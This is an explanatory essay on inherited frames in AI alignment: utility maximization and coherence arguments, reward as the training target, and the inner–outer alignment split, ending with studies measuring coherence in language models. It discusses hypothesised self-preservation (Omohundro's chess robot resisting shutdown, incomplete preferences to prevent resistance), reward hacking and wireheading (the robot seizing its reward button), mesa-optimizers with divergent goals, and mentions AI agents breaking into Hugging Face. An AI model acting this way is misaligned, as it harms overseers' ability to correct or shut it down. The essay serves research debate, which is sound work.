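# Challenging Inherited Frames in AI Alignment: Utility Maximization, Reward and the Inner–Outer Split

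## What a frame is and which ones alignment research inherited

AI alignment is the field of research on getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Its early writers were thinking about machines that did not exist yet, so they borrowed descriptions from other subjects. They took the agent that maximizes expected utility from economics and the agent that maximizes reward from machine learning. In 2019 five researchers proposed splitting the alignment problem into an outer and an inner part. Since 2018 other researchers have argued, mostly in long essays on the field's own forums, that these descriptions misled people, and others have replied at similar length.

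A frame is a way of describing a problem that fixes which objects the problem contains, which questions seem central and what would count as a solution. The alignment researcher John Wentworth explains the idea in *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* with an example from telephone engineering. When Claude Shannon invented information theory at Bell Labs, he gave the company's engineers a way to divide the work of fitting more calls through a wire, though practical compression methods came later. One team could design a cable to carry as many bits per second as possible, another could turn speech into bits, and neither had to know much about the other's work.

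Without that shared description, Wentworth imagines, the cable team wants to maximize bandwidth while the encoding team wants a cable that minimizes crosstalk, the leaking of one conversation into another. Their dispute depends on whether clever encoding can make up for a cable whose designers ignored crosstalk, a factual question that Shannon's theorems answer, even though the teams seem to be talking past each other. On Wentworth's account, then, a frame can be wrong in the fairly ordinary sense that people who adopt it ignore something that matters. A team that agrees on a wrong frame may be worse off than one that keeps arguing, because it goes ahead and lays a cable based on the mistake.

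Wentworth calls alignment a "preparadigmatic" field, meaning that most of its researchers do not yet share a frame, and each has to defend their choice of questions before answering them.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Nobody sets these by hand. As Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the process, programmers specify an objective function that captures what they want, plus a learning algorithm that improves the parameters with respect to it. Often the objective is a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad. The algorithm works out in which direction a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, moves all of them slightly that way, and repeats this many times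 over:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and $\eta$ for the step size. This is called training with gradient updates.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner, or agent, is anything that can act and receive feedback from its surroundings; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives robots, automobiles and drones as examples. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy maps each state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each possible action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next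 piece of text, and the reward might come from a program that checks whether the chatbot's code passes some tests.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) offers the case of an automated trader that learns how to place orders, with realized profit as its reward. The same textbook sets the goal of the whole exercise as a quantity to be made as large as possible. Written out term by term, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

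$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots \big]$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total of future rewards, where $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total.

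Reward, like loss, affects the agent through updates to its parameters. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, the training program adjusts the network so that actions that earned more reward than usual become more probable in similar situations. The agent need not see the reward number. People in this debate disagree about whether it comes to care about that number anyway. The formula above doesn't settle the question, because it ranks policies by the reward they collect and contains no term for what goes on inside them.

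Generalization is what a trained system does in situations that its training did not contain. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red. If the agent is then put into mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may head for either the doors or the red objects. The training record can't show which it will do, because "reach a door" and "reach something red" earned identical reward in every training maze. Much of the argument about alignment is about which of many such equally rewarded rules a network will learn.

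The remaining term comes from economics. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes and so represents how strongly an agent prefers them. To maximize expected utility, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains, an agent gives each outcome a value, estimates how probable each outcome is under each available action, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average:

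$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

A utility function describes an agent's preferences. For example, an agent that values one outcome at 10 and another at 0 will turn down an even chance of either (average 5) for a certain outcome worth 6. A reward is a number that a training program computes and uses to change the agent. Utility and reward are easy to confuse because both are numbers and more is better in both cases.

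### One robot under two descriptions

Alex Turner, a persistent critic of the inherited frames, gives the example of a trash-collecting robot in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. A person trains the robot by pressing a button that delivers reward whenever the robot puts trash into a trash can. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does.

Suppose the robot wants reward. Trash is then only a means of getting it, and a robot that understands the button has good reason to seize it and keep pressing it. The engineers' task is to write a safe reward function, designed and guarded well enough that even a machine seeking the highest possible score does what they intended. Research under this description studies what the reward function leaves out and how a system could fool it.

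Suppose instead that reward only shapes habits. Each button press strengthened whatever computations in the network led to trash going into the can, and the robot has handled a lot of trash but never pressed the button itself. The engineers then have to predict which habits form and how they carry over when the robot is more capable and its surroundings have changed. Turner therefore tells researchers to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximize, and to ask how to "grow good cognition" inside the trained agent.

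The hardware, the button and the update rule are the same in both descriptions. But the descriptions lead to different expectations, such as whether the robot will try to get to the button once it understands what the button does, and to different choices about what a researcher should work on next.

### Three inherited pictures

The mathematics of the utility maximizer goes back to John von Neumann and his successors in mid-twentieth-century economics. It entered the discussion of AI risk largely through Steve Omohundro, who summarized his case at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 (transcribed in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its design, will converge on the same architecture. A system that can rewrite its own software needs its future versions to keep serving its present goals, so it will make those goals explicit as a utility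 function and protect them from change. It will also remove its own irrationalities, because they waste resources by its own standards, until in the limit it behaves like the rational agent of economic theory. Omohundro concluded that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and would seek computing power and other resources, because these help with nearly any goal. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the underlying claim, that agents are open to exploitation unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility, to a paper Omohundro wrote in 2007.

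*Reward as the agent's goal.* This picture came from reinforcement learning itself. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, which Turner quotes at the head of his essay, describes the subject as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still states the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards, and ties this to the utility maximizer by calling it an instance of the maximum expected utility principle. Writers on AI risk took this goal literally and asked what a very capable agent would do to achieve it. Their standard worry was wireheading, named after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centers pressed a lever and refused food. Omohundro already addressed this problem in Memphis. He said that if a chess robot's utility function refers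 to an internal register that counts its wins, the robot can increment the register without playing chess. If the function instead refers to what its designers want to happen in the world, changing the register doesn't help. The picture does hold by construction for AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that no computer could run. AIXI selects its actions to maximize reward, and Turner accepts that description of it.

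*Alignment as two subproblems.* This frame dates to June 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues published "Risks from Learned Optimization". Training searches through possible networks, and they observed that the network it finds might itself search for plans or actions that score well on some objective of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. They used evolution as an analogy, though they did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny: natural selection favored genetic fitness but produced humans, who pursue many other goals and sometimes choose not to have children. The paper distinguished two possible gaps. The objective that programmers write down may differ from what they intend (outer alignment), and the objective that the trained network pursues may differ from the one they wrote down (inner alignment). Jan Leike and others had earlier described a "reward-result gap"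 between the reward model used in training and the objective that the agent's behavior appears to serve, and the 2019 paper treated the inner problem as one kind of that gap. The paper also reframed earlier discussions of "optimization daemons", a term that Hubinger and colleagues considered potentially misleading, partly for its anthropomorphic overtones, and hoped to replace.

### Critics and defenders

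Turner doubted these pictures well before the robot essay. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kind of AI people want, and he has since written that he still believed agents optimize reward when he finished his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. Quintin Pope challenged his assumptions in the conversations that led to the 2022 essay, and Turner credits him again in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, published that December. Rohin Shah criticized the utility maximizer frame by pointing out that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so knowing that a system maximizes one doesn't help you tell whether it pursues goals in the ordinary sense. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argued that the theorems people cite for the utility maximizer don't prove what they are supposed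 to prove.

On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for expected utility in his 2017 introduction, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, has kept the terms outer and inner alignment but revised their definitions. Katja Grace, the primary author of the AI Impacts page, holds a weaker version of the utility picture, in which advanced systems face some pressure to become more coherent and goal-directed, though that pressure may often be too weak to matter.

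These people are not divided over a single question, and a critic of one picture may accept another. They also propose many new terms. Turner, for example, suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove the suggestion of pleasure. A change like that can help someone notice a bad inference, or it can be a relabelling that leaves every prediction, inference and choice of research as it was. So for each new description of the alignment problem, readers can ask whether it changes any of these three things.

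## Coherence arguments and the expected-utility agent

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both support the utility maximizer with what the field calls a coherence argument. With the unstated steps added, it looks roughly as follows:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. That means another available strategy would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.
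2. A sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility.
4. Expected-utility maximizers are goal-directed: they push toward particular outcomes across many situations. They gather resources, and they resist people who try to switch them off or change what they want.
5. So a sufficiently advanced AI will be dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong.

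Yudkowsky supports step 1 by appealing to a family of theorems, which he describes as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". Omohundro argues for step 2 on the grounds that a machine able to rewrite itself will eliminate its own waste. People also argue, more simply, that if humans could spot a wasteful inconsistency in a machine much smarter than themselves, the machine would have spotted it first. Shah disputed the inference from step 3 to step 4, and Thornley later disputed step 1.

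### The axioms and the money pump

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems. It concerns lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of an apple and a 70% chance of a banana. An agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximization of expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
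- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: a preference survives when the same third possibility enters both sides. An agent that prefers apples to bananas also prefers a coin flip between an apple and a cherry to a coin flip between a banana and a cherry.
- Continuity: if X beats Y and Y beats Z, a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the chance of X is high enough, and loses to Y when it is low enough. So no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it spoils a gamble.

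An observer can describe an expected-utility agent's preferences briefly. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but a utility function needs only 500 numbers, one for each outcome. The utility of any lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The theorem itself contains nothing about harm or loss, so people use money pumps to show how an agent's preferences can lead it to lose money. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. It starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader gives it a cherry for the apple plus a cent, then a banana for the cherry plus a cent, then an apple for the banana plus a cent. The agent again has an apple, but only 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one cent.

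Refusing every trade would have left it with the whole dollar, so trading was a dominated strategy. No utility function fits these preferences either, because it would need

$$U(\text{apple}) > U(\text{banana}) > U(\text{cherry}) > U(\text{apple})$$

### Any behavior maximizes something

Shah's 2018 objection begins with a trick. Take any policy at all, and write $\pi(h)$ for the action it takes after a history $h$ of everything that has happened so far. Then define

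$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and add up the scores over time. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches for ten steps scores 10. Any other behavior over those ten steps scores 9 or less, so the twitching robot maximizes this function perfectly. So does an agent that always picks whichever option carries the label "A". A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that it needs a small repair. Once the agent deviates it has to score 0 forever after, or it might deviate in order to keep itself running and collect more points later.

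Neither of these machines gathers resources or fights anyone, so step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The twitching robot doesn't want to trade for anything, so it's hard to say how anyone could exploit it.

The trick works because a utility function can score whole histories as well as the world's final state. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives an everyday example, though she goes on to argue against Shah. A traveler pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home, spending money to end up where she began. The airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted a trip. The agent with the apple might likewise enjoy trading fruit. If utility functions scored only snapshots of the world, the theorem would constrain behavior more, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences concern snapshots.

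He also imagines a universe without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. Such an AI would presumably be no less dangerous than one in our universe. But without chance there are no real lotteries, so most of the axioms don't apply, leaving only the requirement that the AI rank outcomes transitively. It would be odd if that requirement alone implied a catastrophe.

Step 5 has a similar problem. Suppose a utility function that scores histories 1 or 0 mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. This slight error causes no harm beyond a sore toe. Slight errors lead to disaster only when the function describes a particular kind of goal, such as one about whether people's experiences reflect reality.

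Shah does think people are likely to build goal-directed AI. He has since become more inclined to expect it, because he came to see deep reinforcement learning as a possible route to general intelligence. But he argues that this expectation rests on facts about people and training methods, which no theorem about rational choice can replace.

Omohundro's chess robot is a fair test case. One commenter on Shah's essay observed that chess and Go programs became superhuman without any sign of killing other processes to free up resources for a better game. Another commenter offered a thought experiment in which one might. A program like DeepMind's AlphaZero could search so many positions that the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system may then shut down other programs. That frees memory for the search and improves play, so training reinforces the behavior, and the program never needs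 to represent that other programs exist. The problem there comes from memory limits and the way the search grows, and an analysis of utility functions would probably have missed it.

Turner also worked on the missing premise. He proved that if someone draws a reward function at random, independently for each state, then the best policies of a sufficiently farsighted agent tend to steer toward states that keep more final states within reach. Twitching is optimal for some reward functions but not for most. This result gives step 4 some mathematical support, but it depends on an assumption about which reward functions are typical. Turner granted that people don't pick reward functions at random, though he doubted that this mattered much.

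### Which systems the argument was about

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks the argument misses a connection. Two computer programs could predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the whole universe, works out what would follow from every possible movement, and selects the movement that the contrived utility function favors. The second program is far longer but predicts no better.

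By contrast, it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by thinking about how to win than by working through its source code on paper. On this view, a system is goal-directed when treating it as an expected-utility maximizer is the easiest or shortest way to predict it.

Shah answered that this proves too much. For many people without technical training (including, he says, several of his relatives), the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. One possible reply is that a system is more dangerous the more powerful the optimizer its best model describes, which would make laptops and mice mild cases. Another commenter raised a practical problem that would still remain. To find out whether a proposed AI is easiest to predict as a maximizer, a researcher has to work out how it would behave, and could then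 just check whether it deceives people.

A later reviewer of Shah's essay defended Yudkowsky on different grounds, reading him as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. That claim is sensible, and Shah accepts it. He replied that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, but that readers of Yudkowsky's essay come away believing the theorems also show that AI will be goal-directed. The reviewer still wanted to keep studying goal-directed agents, partly because a defense against dangerous AI may require long-term planning in the physical world.

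In a 2026 comment on the essay, Yudkowsky argued that training grades an AI on later outcomes and so penalizes strategies that go in circles. An AI with a utility function over histories could prefer going in circles, but he argued that training would eliminate that preference. He cited AI agents' break-in at the company Hugging Face that year as evidence that real systems are coherent enough to carry out such attacks.

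In reply, another commenter split this into two claims. The first is that developers will train AI in a way that makes it care about outcomes, and the second is that a competent enough AI that cares about outcomes will behave like a utility maximizer. Only the second claim is a coherence argument in the usual sense, and Shah had never denied it.

The same commenter imagined a classroom of teenagers trading on a pretend stock market who care much more about making the ticker show 666 than about finishing with a lot of fake money, so they leave easy profits untaken. A defender of coherence arguments objected that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever trades consistently. This is right about markets, because traders who go broke lose influence. Whether training similarly weeds out AI systems that care about something besides outcomes depends on what the training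 rewards, and answering that question requires evidence about training.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace asks what coherence makes likely instead of what it implies. If every behavior fits some utility function, coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, but it could still make some much more common than others.

She also objects to judging coherence from the outside. In her example, a robot assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner ends up paying $6 for roughly what used to cost $5. An outsider can excuse this, since the robot may enjoy talking to the gym's sales bot. But if the robot internally values a gym membership, a better membership and the owner's money, and weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting $52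 a year by its own standards and has a reason to change.

This depends on the robot having internal preferences that are distinct from its behavior. To make that plausible, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy sitting there, while the second can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

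Pressure toward coherence could come from an AI itself, if it notices its own conflicts and reforms, from designers and selection procedures that favor more consistent systems, or from competition in which inconsistent agents lose. In each case, Grace expects the reformed agent to resemble its old self but waste less. An agent that will trade anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start preferring one exact sequence of red and blue purchases. An agent that wastes less also moves the world more forcefully toward whatever it is pursuing. She and Shah therefore disagree about how advanced machines will behave, not only about the word "goal-directed".

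She notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet many still violate independence in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal pressure to change, because that preference is consistent. And coherence arguments may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences. This seems the most defensible version of the inherited argument. It rests on a guess about what reform and selection usually do rather than on a theorem, and people can look for evidence about that guess.

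### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's 2023 essay, "There are no coherence theorems", challenges step 1. He examined the theorems cited for it and found that none connects dominated strategies to expected utility in the way the argument needs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and two later ones in the same style link axioms to a utility function but do not address exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, as does Cox's theorem.

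The complete class theorem comes closest. It links avoiding dominated policies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro's 2007 derivation also overlooks completeness. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with preferential gaps violates completeness,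 so no utility function can represent its preferences.

A money pump against gaps starts with an agent that holds A, the egg with $10. The agent prefers A to A-minus, the egg with $9, and has a gap between each of these and B, the album. A trader offers B for A, and since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

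But the agent's preferences permitted both trades without requiring either. Thornley suggests that such an agent could adopt a rule of never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent would then refuse A-minus and keep the album, which it considers no worse than A. The rule protects it against every money pump used to argue for completeness.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backward from the last one. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C. It wouldn't do this if it preferred A to both. Now suppose it prefers A to B, so the rule leaves only C. If it also preferred B to C, then by transitivity it would prefer A to C as well, and it wouldn't have passed up A. So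 it can't prefer B to C, and choosing C doesn't go against its preferences.

Wentworth had earlier proposed a different rule, under which an agent trades only for something strictly better than what it holds. This also blocks the trader above. But if the trader offers B for A and then a sweetened version of A for B, Wentworth's agent refuses the first trade and so never gets the sweetened A.

In a comment on the essay, Shah accepted most of its substance but disliked its presentation. He gave a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and no one can pump money from it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but ruling out cycles is much weaker than establishing a utility function. They eventually agreed that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must choose like an expected-utility maximizer. Shah thought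 that earlier authors had merely left out a condition, as people do when they put mathematics into English. But the condition they left out, completeness, is the doubtful one, so omitting it made the argument look much stronger than it was.

Other commenters asked whether completeness is doubtful. One found it reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system without it. Someone suggested markets, which Wentworth had analyzed. The challenger liked the example but thought markets look more like utility maximizers again once the model includes trading over time. Others argued that closing every gap in an agent's preferences might take a hundred times as much computation as leaving some open, and that an agent that closes them arbitrarily to save effort risks creating cyclic preferences, which are exploitable.

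Gustafsson himself raised the most serious objection. When the trader offers A-minus for B, A is no longer available, and neither remaining option is worse than the other. He argues that a rational agent considers only the choices still ahead of it, so it has no reason to care about an offer it can no longer take. His book argues against rules like Thornley's. Thornley answered that this objection concerns what rationality requires, while the argument about AI needs a prediction that advanced systems will ignore what they turned down. A machine with a good memory and a reason to avoid losses might well take it into account. Thornley is right that these are different claims, and nobody in the exchange gave evidence for the prediction.

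A subtler worry is that the rule leads the agent to act as if its preferences were complete. After swapping A for B, it behaves as if it preferred B to A-minus. Thornley conceded that the agent's preferences become complete in effect once it has turned down something better than one of the two options in every pair with a gap between them. With many possible outcomes, that could take a very long time or never happen.

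Thornley writes that AI agents that fit no utility function can still be dangerous, and that ordinary training might produce expected-utility maximizers for reasons unrelated to money pumps. The argument led him to propose deliberately giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. He suspects that safety researchers had overlooked this option because they accepted coherence arguments and so thought such agents weren't viable.

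### Coherence measured in language models

Language models let researchers look for some of this. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each option won. Then they fitted a model in which every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap $d$ between their averages, measured against their combined spread $s$:

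$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the one with the higher average should be preferred about 84% of the time.

More capable models fit this description better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected if answers were coin flips. Bigger models also valued gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the average value of their outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

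Shah's trick can't explain these results away, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so the models' choices can't be reinterpreted as preferences over whole histories. The fit also compresses the data, using 1,000 numbers to summarize preferences across 124,750 pairs, which is close to what Fernandez asks for. The trend with size is what one would expect from something like Grace's pressure, although the study doesn't identify a cause. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, with more success in larger models. This is the closest thing here to evidence of internal preferences, but a network can contain information without that information affecting its behavior.

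The study is much weaker on Thornley's question. It treats a model's ranking as more complete if the model firmly picks the same option regardless of wording. A firm pick probably does reflect a preference, but the pairs that matter here are near 50%. These could be either ties or gaps in the ranking, and a question that permits only "A" or "B" can't distinguish the two. A model that always picks the option listed first also ends up at 50% once the researchers swap the order. Thornley's own test would be more informative because it adds a dollar to one option in an evenly split pair, and if the model still has no preference, its ranking has a gap.

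If half a percent of the roughly 20.7 million triples among 500 outcomes were cyclic, there would be about 100,000 cycles, and one is enough for a money pump. Some of these cycles may come from noise in the answers, and a trader would still have to find one that lasted.

One finding counts against the ideal agent. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later, it discounted the future hyperbolically, so value fell steeply at first and then more slowly. Larger models fitted this pattern better and fitted constant-rate discounting worse. Mazeika and colleagues stress how much weight this gives to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting is also a well-known source of inconsistency. If money that arrives in $t$ months is worth $1/(1+t)$ of its face value, an agent prefers $100 today to $150 next month (100 against 75). If both payments are a year further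 away, it prefers the $150 (10.7 against 7.7). It might therefore pay to switch to the later payment a year ahead, then pay to switch back when the $100 comes due. The experiment always offered money today as one option, so it didn't test for this reversal directly.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, started from failures. When a model does something its users don't want, does it miss in the same way every time or in a different way each time? They asked the same question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance:

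$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

In their coding tasks, for example, a model's program either passes or fails a given test. If it passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, so error-incoherence on that test is $p$. A model that never passes scores 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9. The name is therefore a bit misleading, since a model with very "incoherent" errors may usually get things right.

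Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so they also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still markedly less consistent, though about as accurate.

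As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. Averaging several answers or allowing more reasoning made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

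That prediction is plausible for the systems they tested, but error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, and that share can rise while a model gets steadier. If total error falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and the variance share rises from 50% to 80%, variance drops from 0.05 to 0.016. The study also measures error against a target the researchers chose, while coherence arguments concern whether an agent serves its own preferences. An agent that is indifferent between two wrong answers could alternate between them without any inconsistency. So the study doesn't show whether step 1 holds. It does count against assuming that a more capable model will be easier to describe by a single goal when it fails at long and difficult tasks.

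The two studies may be compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether capability brings coherence. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected one-letter answers, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors were most consistent where models reasoned least. A model's preferences could be consistent in quick comparisons but stop guiding its behavior over a long chain of actions.

Neither result closely resembles Omohundro's machine, which defends itself against being switched off. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about its own disconnection, it gave a different response in nearly every sample. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models ranked futures lower when those futures reversed the models' strongest preferences, but added that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, several generations behind the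 strongest systems of late 2026.

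## The essay "Reward is not the optimization target"

Even if an advanced AI pursues some goal consistently, we can't tell from a coherence argument which goal it will be. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, the usual answer was reward, which Turner disputed in *Reward is not the optimization target* in July 2022. An appendix quotes the top search results for "reinforcement learning", which describe the agent's job as maximizing reward. Turner thinks many experts believe this literally on very little evidence.

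In a retrospective of December 2025, he divided the essay into three claims:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent is trying to get.
- In realistic settings, a reward function does not represent a goal.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't mainly pursue the reward signal.

Only the claim about what trained systems will pursue is a prediction. If someone trained an agent that cared only about reward, that result would still need an explanation, because it doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning.

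Turner predicts that agents won't become reward optimizers, but he defines the term strictly. An agent qualifies only if it reliably chooses reward without finishing its task over finishing its task without reward. It doesn't need an explicit idea of reward. Someone out for pizza with friends would qualify if they preferred the brain's reward signal with no pizza to pizza with no reward signal.

Reward shaping makes the claim about goals easier to see. Programmers often give extra reward for intermediate steps so that learning goes faster. A trash-collecting robot might get 0.1 for approaching a soda can and 1 for putting it in the bin. Nobody values the approach for its own sake, and the owner wouldn't want a robot that kept walking up to cans and backing away. The programmer gives the 0.1 to change how the robot behaves. Turner therefore describes reward as a reinforcement schedule, a plan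 for strengthening some behaviors at some times, rather than a kind of utility function.

In the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Turner concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all". On his own website, he concluded more mildly that reward does not automatically describe the trained AI's values. The milder claim is easier to defend, since designers can choose a reward function precisely because it ranks outcomes the way they do. Shah often has to explain that a policy may not pursue reward, but he was less convinced that it is wrong to call reward the objective of training.

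### One step of training

The simplest policy-gradient rule changes the network's parameters $\theta$ after an action $a$ in a situation $s$ as follows:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the general step size, and the reward $r$ scales this particular step.

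Suppose the robot sees a can and may either bin it or leave it. The network computes a score for each action, $z_1$ for binning and $z_2$ for leaving, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}}$$

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The robot happens to bin the can and its trainer presses the button, for a reward of 1. For the action taken, the gradient is $1 - \pi_1 = 0.5$ for its own score and $-\pi_2 = -0.5$ for the other one. With a learning rate of 1, the new scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and

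$$\pi_1 = \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.73$$

The robot will now bin the can 73% of the time. A second rewarded success would raise this to about 82%. A reward of 0 at the first step would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 27%.

The rule doesn't depend on why the robot put the can in the bin. One part of the network may have recognized trash and another part moved the arm toward it, or the network may have represented the trainer's approval and worked out how to get it. In either case, the update strengthens whatever parameters made the action more likely, so it neither creates nor prevents a desire for reward.

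Turner makes the same point with the pizza. If a diner was thinking "the pizza shop is nearby" and "I'm hungry, so raise the slice", the reward makes those thoughts more likely to come up in similar situations. If the diner was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward strengthens that thought, and the diner becomes slightly more motivated by reward. Turner usually says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He adopted this wording in a November 2022 revision because his first version described reward as strengthening existing computations, which he came to think wasn't true in general.

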